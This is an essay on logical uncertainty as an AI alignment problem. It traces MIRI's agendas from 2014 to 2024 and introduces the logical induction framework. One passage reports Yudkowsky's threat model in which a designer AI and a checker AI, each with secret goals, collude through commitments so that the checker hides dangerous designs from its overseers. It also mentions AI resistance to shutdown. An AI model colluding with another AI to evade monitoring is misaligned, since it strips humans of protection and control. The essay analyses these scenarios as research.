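# Did logical induction remove logical uncertainty from the list of alignment problems?

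## Logical uncertainty and why it was called an alignment problem

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. For example, someone who has read a computer program but not run it may have no idea what it will print, though they could work it out by thinking more, without observing anything new. Philosophers and statisticians have studied this kind of uncertainty since at least 1950. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made it one of the main topics of its research agenda for AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that reliably pursue goals that are good for people. MIRI's researchers published a partial solution called logical induction in 2016. By 2018 MIRI no longer gave the problem its own category, and the best-known later list of alignment difficulties, which MIRI's co-founder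 Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2022, does not include it by name. Whether this happened because logical induction solved the problem depends on what the problem was and why researchers had considered it part of alignment.

Suppose one machine prints "odd" or "even" according to a coin toss that nobody saw, and another does so according to the 87,653rd digit of π, using a program that anyone may read. A sensible person with no calculator gives even odds on both. The uncertainty about the coin is empirical, because somebody has to look at the coin to learn how it landed. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the new probability. The uncertainty about the digit is logical, because the person already knows everything that fixes the answer and lacks only the calculation. Most practical problems involve both kinds. The example is adapted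 from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), in which MIRI's researchers presented their partial solution to logical uncertainty.

A laptop could remove the uncertainty about the 87,653rd digit of π in a moment. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, pointed out that nobody has the computing resources to find the 10<sup>100</sup>th. Most people would still give it about a 1/10 chance of being a 7, even though the digit isn't random and nobody at the time had proved that the ten digits appear equally often in π. Mathematicians make finer guesses of the same sort. Before any divisibility test, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 for a number around 10<sup>100</sup>. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their confidence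 in the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two), but they had no rule for how far to raise it.

### Why standard probability theory has no room for it

The laws of probability rule out assigning 1/2 to the π machine, even though it seems natural to treat both machines alike. To see why, let φ be the claim that the π machine prints "odd", and suppose that φ is true.

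1. Then φ is a truth of arithmetic, which follows from the axioms by a long calculation.
2. Whatever follows from the axioms alone still follows when one adds a further premise. So, given the axioms, "1+1=2" implies φ.
3. If A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), because B holds in every case in which A holds.
4. So Pr(1+1=2) ≤ Pr(φ), and a reasoner who is certain that 1+1=2 must be certain of φ.
5. If φ is false instead, the same steps applied to "even" give Pr(φ) = 0.

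Either way the reasoner may not answer 1/2. Anyone who obeys the laws must already be as sure about the digit as about 1+1=2.

The problem is not confined to step 3. Yuan lists three conditions that define a coherent assignment of probabilities to sentences: a tautology gets probability 1; logically equivalent sentences get equal probabilities; and the probability of φ equals the probability of "φ and ψ" plus that of "φ and not ψ". Relative to the axioms of arithmetic, every theorem is equivalent to a tautology, so the first two conditions alone give every theorem probability 1.

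According to a result that Yuan credits to the logician Haim Gaifman, an assignment that gives probability 1 to a set of axioms is coherent exactly when it amounts to a probability distribution over the models of those axioms. The models are the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. A coherent reasoner can therefore be unsure which structure is the intended one, and so be unsure about sentences that the axioms leave undecided. It cannot be unsure about the 87,653rd digit of π, because that digit is the same in every model. The assumption that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs is usually called logical omniscience.

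Giving up the assumption weakens a famous defence of the probability laws, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti based on Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a reasoner would accept one at a time and that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a person pays 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the π machine prints "even". If the digit is odd, the ticket loses in every possible case, and a bookie who has calculated the digit can keep selling such tickets at a sure profit. A bookie who has peeked at the coin also has an edge, but that bet is not a Dutch book, because the coin could have landed the other way. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Ellery Eells with observing in 1990 that avoiding every Dutch book is an implausibly strong standard, because the bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. Their construction starts from a weaker version of that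 standard.

Philosophers of science also encountered a problem with logical omniscience. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit departs from Newton's predictions, and when general relativity explained the departure, they counted the old observation as strong new support for the theory. A perfect Bayesian could not do this, because it would have checked every hypothesis against all the evidence from the start. Clark Glymour raised this problem of old evidence in 1980, and some philosophers suspected that solving the problem of logical omniscience would help with it.

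Omniscience is also built into the most ambitious formal theory of learning that MIRI's researchers took as a model. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that watches a sequence of bits and guesses what comes next. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the source of the bits, and it gives shorter programs more weight. In symbols, the prior weight of a sequence x is

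M(x) = Σ 2<sup>−|p|</sup>,

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output on a fixed universal computer begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. As data arrive, the predictor discards the programs that got a bit wrong and lets the rest vote by weight. Garrabrant and colleagues give the reasons for admiring Solomonoff induction: every computable sequence gets some prior probability, simpler hypotheses get more, and the predictor does as well as any computable rival up to a constant amount of error. The choice of universal computer affects the weights, though the effect fades with enough data.

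Evaluating the sum requires knowing which programs have output that begins with x. This means knowing what every program prints, including those that run for a very long time and those that never print another bit, and no algorithm can compute that. Solomonoff's predictor is assumed to have this information. The π machine's program is one of its hypotheses, and it already has that program's output, so it has no uncertainty about what the program prints. The theory covers uncertainty about which program is running, but not uncertainty about what a known program does.

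### Attempts before 2014

The gap was well known. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, I. J. Good recognised by 1950 that a coherent distribution requires omniscience, and he proposed a weaker kind of coherence for limited reasoners. Gaifman formalised coherence over logical sentences in 1964. Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that a reasoner should have to respect Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only after proving that A implies B. Hacking's rule allows a person to give even odds on the π machine until the calculation is finished, but it also allows 3 per cent or 99 per cent. It therefore leaves open the most important question, which is how to make a good guess before the proof arrives.

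One way to get guesses is to find a sound prior over sentences and let a limited reasoner approximate it. In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Abram Demski tried to extend Solomonoff's idea to logic. Applying Solomonoff's predictor directly to a sequence whose nth bit records whether sentence n is true fails because the predictor has no information that the bits stand for sentences. It therefore leaves some probability on the negation of a sentence already accepted. Demski instead built theories at random. A simple grammar generates sentences one after another, short ones more often, and each new sentence joins the theory unless it contradicts those already in it. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in a theory built this way. A provable sentence never contradicts a consistent theory, so it eventually gets in, and the prior is coherent.

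No program can run this process exactly, because none can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent, but Demski showed how to approximate it. The program grows a sample theory, spends a time t looking for contradictions after each new sentence, and backtracks if it finds one. It stops when the theory contains either the sentence in question or its negation, then raises t and starts again. As t grows, undetected contradictions become rarer, and the share of samples that contain the sentence tends to its prior probability. At any finite stage the program has caught only some of the contradictions, so its estimates are those of a reasoner with limited deductive power.

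They are not always good estimates. *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains a counterexample. Suppose one learns that a property Q holds for exactly 90 per cent of the numbers from 1 to 10<sup>100</sup>, and then picks a number in that range using a formula that is too large to evaluate and has no special connection to Q. The sensible probability that Q holds for that number is 0.9, but Demski's prior gives roughly 0.5. According to a reply in the same discussion, the failure came from the design of the early proposals, which generalised from proofs but could not generalise from patterns. Giving a probability of 1/10 that a far digit of π is a 7 requires generalising from a pattern.

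Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, started instead from a list of desired properties. Probabilities should agree with what one knows, reduce to ordinary deduction when they are all 0 or 1, permit learning from experience, and in particular permit the confirmation of general laws. For the last property they used Gaifman's condition, which requires the probability of "every x has property ψ" to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n objects all have it. A reasoner who meets this condition and keeps seeing true instances of a law will approach certainty in it, provided the law's initial probability was above zero. They proved that probabilities with all these properties exist.

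Distributions that satisfy Gaifman's condition without restriction exist, but in July 2013 Demski reported that no computer can approximate one, in a reply to Laurent (2013) in the mailing-list thread *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*. The argument assumes a reasoner who accepts the basic facts of arithmetic. A Π<sub>1</sub> statement has the form "for every x, ψ(x)", where a computer can check each instance. If the statement is true, every finite batch of instances has probability 1, so by Gaifman's condition the whole statement has probability 1. A Π<sub>2</sub> statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that ψ(x, y)". If it is true, one can verify each instance by finding the y, so the same step gives the whole statement probability 1. False Π<sub>2</sub> statements get probability 0. A program that approximated the distribution would thus converge on the right verdict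 for every Π<sub>2</sub> statement, and computability theory rules such a program out.

At a MIRI workshop that month, Will Sawin, then at Princeton, and Demski proved an impossibility result, which MIRI released the following year in *New report* (2014). They weakened the demand so that a reasoner only had to become confident of a true Π<sub>1</sub> statement after seeing enough examples of it. As MIRI summarised the proof, even this weaker demand, together with some plausible coherence properties, forces a computable reasoner to give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π<sub>2</sub> statements. The prior of Hutter and colleagues therefore has no computable approximation, and no computable theory could satisfy the whole wish-list. A theory that was both computable and coherent in the limit would have to give up some attractive form of learning. Garrabrant and colleagues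 later chose to give up Gaifman's.

### The 2014 agenda

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) made logical uncertainty a matter for AI safety. Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they divide the work into three parts: designing agents that reliably pursue whatever goals they have, designing agents that tolerate their makers' mistakes, and specifying the goals. Logical uncertainty belongs to the first part, which also includes realistic world-models (how to describe learning by an agent that is part of the world it studies), decision theory, and Vingean reflection (reasoning about agents smarter than oneself).

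Soares and Fallenstein pose two technical problems about logical uncertainty. One, "impossible possibilities", concerns what a logically uncertain reasoner spreads its probability over. Both alternatives for the coin machine are ways the world could be, but one of the two alternatives for the π machine is a contradiction, and the reasoner cannot tell which. The standard answer in the literature is to use complete, consistent assignments of truth values to all sentences, which only an omniscient reasoner can recognise. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that a limited reasoner could work with any assignment that looks consistent so far and drop it once a contradiction appears. They ask how such a reasoner can approximate a probability distribution over complete theories.

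"Logical priors" concerns the starting weights. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the usual axioms of arithmetic do not settle every sentence, so many complete theories extend them, and a prior has to divide its weight among these theories in a way that a bounded reasoner can approximate. Soares and Fallenstein judged none of the existing candidates fully satisfactory, and added that nobody yet knew which properties a logical prior ought to have or which combinations were possible. They wrote in the abstract of their companion paper, in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty existed. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* records that its researchers then found one way to make probabilities respect logical relations between sentences and another to make them follow observed frequencies, as with the digits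 of π, but found it hard to do both with one method.

To explain why an organisation worried about dangerous AI should care about logical uncertainty, Soares and Fallenstein start from the claim that advanced agents will reason under it nearly all the time. This claim is hard to dispute. An agent reasons under logical uncertainty whenever it works out where a plan would lead, what a program would do if run, or what follows from something it has just observed. An agent that models the world it sits in can't avoid doing so, because it can't compute everything that a world containing it will do.

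They go on to say that if we are to rely on such an agent, its reasoning of this kind has to be trustworthy. Testing alone will not establish that, because a capable search process finds solutions its designers never imagined. Their example is an evolutionary algorithm tasked with producing an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. It turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. This solution would not have appeared in a simulation that contained only the features that seemed relevant.

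Soares and Fallenstein's argument depends mainly on the claim that justified trust in a system needs a formal account of its task. One must know exactly what problem the system is meant to solve, and why the practical system can be expected to solve it. The first is theory, which people can work on early, while the second has to wait until there are practical systems to study. Soares and Fallenstein use chess as a comparison. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play it, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of moves and replies. No computer can search that tree to the end, but programmers can judge their shortcuts against the ideal. In 2014 there was no such ideal for logical uncertainty. Solomonoff's predictor could not serve as one, since it never has to guess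 what a known program will do.

The comparison shows that an unusable ideal can organise practical work, but it leaves open whether an AI system must have such a theory behind it before people can trust it. Soares and Fallenstein grant that application has often come before theory. They worry that builders might reach superintelligence with heuristics that nobody understands, and that the missing theory would then be needed immediately.

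In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein report an objection that was already circulating. Some readers thought that logical uncertainty and decision theory sounded like general AI theory, and that a list of alignment problems should give more room to constraining AI systems or teaching them human values. Good guesses about the π machine are useful to any agent, whatever its goals. Soares and Fallenstein accept that a satisfactory theory might help people build intelligent systems of every kind. They reply that it would make aligned systems in particular much easier to design, because designers could check a heuristic against a stated ideal instead of relying on intuition alone.

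The reply is stronger for decision theory than for logical uncertainty. In decision theory, they can name a flawed method, ordinary causal reasoning, that may be good enough to support a superintelligent system but would still lead it to act badly in a systematic way, and more intelligence would not remove that danger. Their section on logical uncertainty describes no comparable failure. An agent that guesses badly about the consequences of its plans seems merely less competent, and its builders would have strong commercial reasons to fix that. The case for calling logical uncertainty an alignment problem therefore depends mostly on the broader claim that nobody should trust reasoning for which there is no theory. A reader who rejects that claim can agree that logical uncertainty is a real and unsolved problem and still question whether it belongs on the list.

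Soares and Fallenstein chose topics by four criteria. A topic had to be tractable without a working design for an advanced AI, uncrowded, focused on alignment more than on intelligence in general, and unsafe to leave for AI systems to work out later. They think it safe to delegate computer vision, since an able automated engineer could improve it even if its own sight were poor at first. They think it far riskier to ask a machine for good ways to revise one's confidence in claims before humans have a theory of what "good" means there. Probability theory provides such a theory for the coin machine, but there was none for the π machine, so logical uncertainty fits the fourth criterion better than the third.

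These criteria are for choosing research projects, not for ranking dangers. Soares and Fallenstein call program verification, the mathematical proof that software does what its specification requires, absolutely crucial for very reliable programs, but they leave it out because many researchers already work on it. A topic can drop off a list made this way because somebody solved it, because progress stalled, because enough other researchers took it up, because its link to alignment came to look weaker, or because AI systems became able to do the work. In the last four cases, the original difficulty may remain.

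## When logical uncertainty disappeared from lists of difficulties

MIRI used "logical uncertainty" as the name of a research category from 2014 until March 2018. Yudkowsky's June 2022 list of alignment difficulties omits it. The end of the category and the omission, four years apart, both need explaining, and the documents on either side of them were written for different purposes.

### Two agendas that left it out in 2016

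In 2014 logical uncertainty was one of six topics on Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, studied partly to help with the others. They thought two more problems on the agenda seemed to need a theory of it. One was naturalized induction, which asks how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent and runs its computations. The other was the problem of counterfactuals, in which a deterministic agent has to ask what would happen if it did something it will not do.

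The next two agendas appeared in the summer of 2016, and neither includes logical uncertainty. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), published in June, sets out five problems about accidents in machine learning. The six researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted problems that people could already run experiments on. They illustrated the five with an office cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess. It cannot ask the staff about every stray object before throwing it out. It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting with ways to mop, or apply habits learned in the office on a factory floor where they are dangerous.

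MIRI was changing direction at the same time. In May, MIRI (2016) announced that half of its team would spend most of the following year or more on a new machine learning agenda, and the rest of their time on the existing one. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out the new agenda in July. Four of its eight topics were about building systems that notice when their training data leave a question open, imitate people faithfully, help an overseer judge their work, and pursue goals about the world instead of their own sensors. The other four were cautious concepts, small side effects, stopping when a task is done well enough, and avoiding built-in incentives to manipulate the operators.

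The closest thing to logical uncertainty in either document is the problem of a system that can't recognize when its training hasn't prepared it for a case. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to measure brightness. A better system would have noticed that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and asked for help. But the network needed information that no amount of thought about its existing pictures could supply, whereas finding a digit of π takes only thought.

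Both groups had heard of logical uncertainty when they left it out. Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, had proposed a prior over logical sentences, which Soares and Fallenstein cite in the 2014 agenda. Amodei and colleagues mention MIRI's research on very advanced AI, call it more philosophical than their own, and note that it had not focused much on modern machine learning. Taylor and colleagues say they drew their eight topics from the parts of the 2014 agenda about specifying goals and tolerating mistakes. They describe highly reliable agent design, the part that contained logical uncertainty, as a separate research programme, and say they value it. Two of the four, Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch, also co-wrote the logical induction paper, which MIRI released that September.

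Both agendas came out before logical induction, so neither group can have left out logical uncertainty because logical induction had dealt with it. They left it out because it did not fit their aim of finding problems in machine learning that researchers in that field could work on.

### The merger of March 2018

*2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), published by MIRI, dropped logical uncertainty as a separate category. Scott Garrabrant, the lead author of the logical induction paper, had taken over forecasting MIRI's progress, and he recategorized its alignment research. He combined the problems that MIRI had filed under "logical uncertainty" and "naturalized induction" into one category, which he first called "naturalized world-models" and renamed "embedded world-models" in November. It covers agents that have to model a large physical world with no sharp line between themselves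 and their surroundings.

Logical uncertainty was no longer a separate item, but Garrabrant still listed it first among the central examples of the new category. The others were naturalized induction, models of the world at several levels of detail, and "ontological crises", in which an agent discovers that the things its goals refer to are not part of the world as it now understands it. He recommended the logical induction paper as introductory reading, and his examples of recent work included "Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty". He also predicted modest progress on the category during the rest of 2018, which suggests he did not consider the problem finished.

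There was good reason to group logical uncertainty with world-modeling. Soares and Fallenstein had pointed out in 2014 that an agent modeling the world it sits in can't avoid reasoning under logical uncertainty. MIRI also treats the two problems as one in its progress scores for 2015 to 2017, which use its old categories.

Other names disappeared in the same reshuffle. Garrabrant grouped most of the work on Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value learning under a new heading, "robust delegation". Of the old categories, only decision theory kept its name. Nobody at MIRI thought error tolerance was solved. One of its main problems was corrigibility, meaning an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, and four years later Yudkowsky was still reporting that MIRI had failed to solve it. The loss of a heading in March 2018 is therefore very weak evidence that anyone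 had solved the corresponding problem.

Later that year Garrabrant and Abram Demski published *Embedded Agency*, a long introduction to the four main categories in the new scheme. Logical uncertainty appears there too, in the discussion of embedded world-models.

### What the 2022 list is a list of

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, published in June 2022, explains why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, to kill everyone if development continues on anything like its current path. MIRI keeps a later, edited copy on its website with 36 numbered items, none of which mentions logical uncertainty by name.

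His test for including a problem differs from that of a research agenda. The list covers what we are "not on course to solve in practice in time", with only one chance to get it right once a system is powerful enough to be deadly. He does not claim that any of it is impossible. He thinks that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

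The two tests admit different items. Soares and Fallenstein passed over even a crucial problem, such as program verification, if enough other people were working on it. Yudkowsky has no reason to leave out a problem because many people already work on it or because nobody knows where to start. His fourth item could never have been a topic on a technical agenda: no single group can prevent the danger by deciding not to build AGI, since others will build it soon afterwards.

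Logical uncertainty probably would not have passed Yudkowsky's test in 2014. Soares and Fallenstein argued for studying it on general grounds of trust, and they described no way in which bad guesses about mathematics would lead an AI system to kill people. If the problem would not have been on such a list in 2014, its absence in 2022 isn't a change that needs explaining.

Yudkowsky's standard for AI systems had also fallen a long way. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein had asked for a formal understanding of why people could trust a system. In 2022 Yudkowsky says he is not asking for provable alignment or certainty. He would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he no longer cares what method produces it. He still wants "justifiable cause to believe" that the system will not kill everyone, and one could argue that such a belief needs a theory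 of the system's reasoning. But he complains about a different kind of missing knowledge, saying that nobody knows how to put a particular goal into a neural network or check that it is there.

Some of MIRI's older topics did make the list. In item 23, on corrigibility, Yudkowsky writes that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down. In item 19, he says there is no known way to make a system's goals refer to particular things in the world instead of to its sense data or rewards. That problem is very close to one of the eight topics in the machine-learning agenda he co-wrote in 2016. Both items concern an AI system's goals or whether it will accept correction. The list also has no item on naturalized induction, so logical uncertainty was not the only topic about how an agent should reason that was left out.

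### Logical uncertainty as something the AI is good at

Item 35 of the list does mention the ability to reason under logical uncertainty, as something that advanced AI systems will have. Yudkowsky argues there against using AI systems to keep each other in check. In his example, one AI designs nanotechnology and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while a second AI checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The people in charge hope that the checker will report anything dangerous. But the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify that commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it does better by keeping quiet, and the people have no protection.

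Yudkowsky writes that such AIs could coordinate by reasoning about "(probability distributions over) each others' code". The checker may have empirical uncertainty about which program the designer is running. It also faces logical uncertainty about what each possible program would do, because it usually can't run the program through every situation. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced AIs to handle this logical uncertainty well enough to strike a deal. But in item 34 he gives humans' inability to reason reliably about the code of superintelligences as a reason we could not join in.

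The idea goes back to work by Bárász and colleagues, which Soares and Fallenstein of MIRI described in 2014, on programs that play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. The programs could read each other's source code and based their moves on what they could prove about their opponent. Some of them cooperated reliably in a single round without being open to exploitation. Soares and Fallenstein saw this as a promising step towards a theory of counterfactuals. By 2022 a more general form of this ability to cooperate by reasoning about each other's code, using probabilities instead of proofs, had become a reason to think that human safeguards would fail.

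Item 25 could also be read as describing logical uncertainty, in this case that of humans. Yudkowsky says that we have no idea what is going on inside the huge arrays of numbers that make up a modern AI model. Its developers can read all the numbers, which together with the input determine what the model will compute. They are a little like someone who has the program for the π machine but can't say what it will print. Yudkowsky treats this as a problem of transparency and does not connect it with MIRI's earlier work, but it fits the definition of logical uncertainty at least as well as many of the examples in the 2014 agenda.

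By 2025 MIRI was writing mainly for the public and for governments. *The problem*, which MIRI posted on its website in February 2025 and on LessWrong in August, introduces AI as an extinction threat and does not mention logical uncertainty. MIRI divides the technical difficulty into outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal for an AI, and inner alignment, which is getting any particular goal into it at all. It considers inner alignment more fundamental because developers train modern AI systems rather than design their internals. MIRI still describes a missing theory, as it did in 2014, but the theory is now about what training produces rather than how an ideal reasoner should guess. It says that one could imagine a theory of intelligence that would connect how an AI behaves in training with how it would behave once it had a real chance to take over, and that nobody is anywhere near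 having one.

### What happened to the research programme

Perhaps the problem left the lists because the people working on it lost their jobs. That did happen, but in 2024.

According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, agent foundations research was its main focus from 2013, and from 2017 to 2020 new projects that involved more engineering took its place. MIRI kept most of this newer work private. Nate Soares, co-author of the 2014 agenda and by then MIRI's executive director, later described the part he was most excited about as an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that people could align. These foundations were not to depend on gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections used to train today's neural networks. So agent foundations was no longer MIRI's first priority when Garrabrant merged the categories in March 2018.

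In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project that began in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind it. His remark was not a verdict on agent foundations, the research area that includes logical uncertainty.

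The same statement shows that research on logical uncertainty was continuing under other names. MIRI listed infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false, as one of the two pieces of public work it found most interesting that year. MIRI liked it because it seemed to apply to so many problems, including how to combine probability with logic. Demski chose the essay "Radical Probabilism" as one of his own highlights. He said it could be seen as an explanation of the older logical induction result, but he thought it also pointed to an important change of perspective.

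MIRI dates the start of its retreat from alignment research to late 2020 and 2021. It didn't try to expand its agent foundations team in 2021 and 2022, but the team stayed the same size, so MIRI was still employing people to work on embedded agency when Yudkowsky published his list. The larger change came in 2023, after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some at MIRI had expected and the public was more willing to listen to warnings about extinction. In a January 2024 update, MIRI said it expected to put policy and communications ahead of research. Soares and Yudkowsky had gone further and concluded that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting technical alignment. Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote to the update, arguing that MIRI should keep a substantial focus on research and that its experience with agent foundations could help it produce theoretical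 frameworks to support regulation.

In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as a separate group with its own restricted funding. Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. ALTER (2024), an Israeli organisation, reported that its American sister project had hired Appel to do related work on a mathematical approach to AI safety.

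MIRI's explanation was that AI had advanced quickly, and that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI did not say that the team had finished its work or had been studying the wrong problems. It praised the team for a real attempt at one of humanity's most important challenges, but an employer's praise for departing staff is weak evidence. The explanation is more credible because it agrees with what MIRI had been saying about alignment research in general since 2020.

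### Four senses of "retired"

The claim that logical uncertainty was retired as an alignment problem could mean at least four things. More than one could be true, but we would expect different evidence for each.

Logical uncertainty may have disappeared from the lists because it was solved. If so, the researchers who had worked on it should have said so, later work should use the result without reopening the question, and the problem should have left the lists after the result appeared. The timing fits for MIRI's own categories, since logical induction came out about eighteen months before the merger. But Garrabrant, who knew the result as well as anyone, was still presenting logical uncertainty as an open research problem in 2018. Perhaps the main part was solved and the rest was too small for its own category. Testing that requires looking at what logical induction guarantees and how much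 it left unsolved.

Another possibility is that logical uncertainty was reclassified. We would then expect the same people to be asking the same questions under a new name, ideally with a note showing where the old categories went. The 2018 plan contains such a note. Reclassification is enough to explain why the heading disappeared, but it can't explain why logical uncertainty is missing from the 2022 list, which has no item for embedded world-models either.

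Researchers might instead have judged that logical uncertainty was not a danger. They would admit that nobody has a full theory of it, but argue that an AI that reasons badly about logic will merely be weak, or that ordinary training will make it good enough. If so, problems that this argument doesn't cover should have stayed on the lists, as corrigibility did. Item 35 fits this explanation, and so does item 21, where Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs in a way that it does not correct its goals. The explanation would be doubtful if he or his colleagues had also described how poor logical reasoning could itself cause a catastrophe.

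Finally, MIRI might have dropped logical uncertainty along with the rest of the programme. If so, it should have disappeared around the time the staff left, together with the programme's other problems, solved or not, and MIRI should have cited time or money as the reason. The events of 2024 fit this well, but they came six years after the merger and two years after Yudkowsky's list. The change of priorities in 2017 fits the date of the merger better, but work on logical uncertainty continued after 2017, and decision theory, which belonged to the same programme, kept its heading.

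## The logical induction criterion and the algorithm that meets it

By early 2016 MIRI had two separate methods, one for logical relations and one for frequencies. Good guesses about the π machine have to account for both. The probabilities of "odd" and "even" should add up to 1, and each should be about 1/2. Logical induction came out of an attempt to handle both with a single method.

### Two methods that would not combine

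MIRI's work on frequencies came first. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) used a sequence of powers of 3 that starts with 27, followed by 3<sup>27</sup> (about 7.6 trillion) and then a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion 3s. Nobody is likely ever to learn the first digit of the third number. But about 30.1 per cent of the powers of 3 begin with a 1, so 0.301 is the sensible probability that this one does.

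A program could pass this test by having the number built in, so they wanted a general method. Their algorithm tries many candidate probabilities for a sentence and compares each with the sentences it has had time to settle. A candidate does well if sentences in simple classes that include this one have been true at about that rate, and if no quick program can pick out members of the class that are true at a different rate. They could not show that the probabilities converge for sentences the axioms never settle. They ended by asking whether any machine could both pass a general version of the test and approach a coherent assignment of probabilities.

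Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, treated the same problem as a choice among forecasters when the answers arrive later and later. Long delays make a good forecaster hard to tell from a lucky one. Suppose forecasters must predict one fair coin toss once before seeing the result, the next toss ten times, the next 100 times, and so on, and the penalty for each prediction is the square of its error. A good forecaster always says 0.5 and gets a penalty of 1/4 each time, or 27.75 in total over the first three tosses. A gambler who is always certain of heads has a total penalty of at most 11 if the third toss lands heads and at least 100 if it lands tails. The next toss counts 1,000 times and outweighs all the earlier ones combined, so the gambler keeps returning to the lead.

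The algorithm EvOp compares two forecasters only on a chain of predictions in which each prediction is made after the previous one's answer arrives. A forecaster therefore gets no extra credit for betting 1,000 times on the same coin toss. EvOp provably approaches the best possible predictions on a sequence, provided that one of its forecasters makes them and that every answer eventually arrives.

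*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) dealt with logical relations between sentences. Earlier methods such as Demski's guaranteed coherent probabilities only in the limit, so a program could give a theorem any probability until it found the proof. The new requirement applies before the proof is found. Suppose a program can quickly write out three lists of sentences, and one can prove, for every n, that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true. The sum of the probabilities that the reasoner gives those sentences in its nth round must then approach 1 as n grows, even if the proofs are much too long for it to have found them.

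They met this requirement by modifying Demski's random theories. Their procedure draws random programs instead of single random sentences, and adds everything a program prints to the theory unless it finds a contradiction. A short program that prints an endless list of theorems will probably be drawn early, and the whole list then enters the theory. But the procedure doesn't count how often similar claims have been true. Garrabrant and colleagues said they had no reason to expect it to give a far digit of π a 1/10 chance of being a 7, and that it was not yet clear how to reconcile the procedure with the work on frequencies.

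MIRI announced the two 2016 papers together in April and described combining their results as the remaining open problem. According to MIRI's *New paper*, which announced logical induction that September, the researchers were surprised that their simple algorithms for the two tasks were so incompatible. Garrabrant developed logical induction while trying to do both tasks at once.

In a betting market, both kinds of knowledge are ways to make money. If the reasoner's probabilities for "odd" and "even" add up to 1.3, someone who knows that only one can be true can sell bets on both at a profit. If the reasoner keeps giving far digits of π a 30 per cent chance of being a 7, someone who has noticed that only about a tenth of them are 7s can sell those bets and profit on average. A reasoner whose probabilities allow neither profit must have learned both patterns.

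### Sentences, prices and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues make this precise in *Logical Induction*. The reasoner assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language with the connectives "not", "and", "or", "implies" and "if and only if". The language can include arithmetic if we treat a sentence beginning "there is an x such that" as a single unit that the connectives can join to other sentences.

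A deductive process supplies the theorems. It is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D<sub>1</sub> ⊆ D<sub>2</sub> ⊆ D<sub>3</sub> and so on, where D<sub>n</sub> contains the theorems available on day n. In the standard example, D<sub>n</sub> contains every sentence with a proof of at most n characters from the Peano axioms, the usual axioms for whole numbers. One can also picture the process as a public database to which mathematicians add computer-checked proofs.

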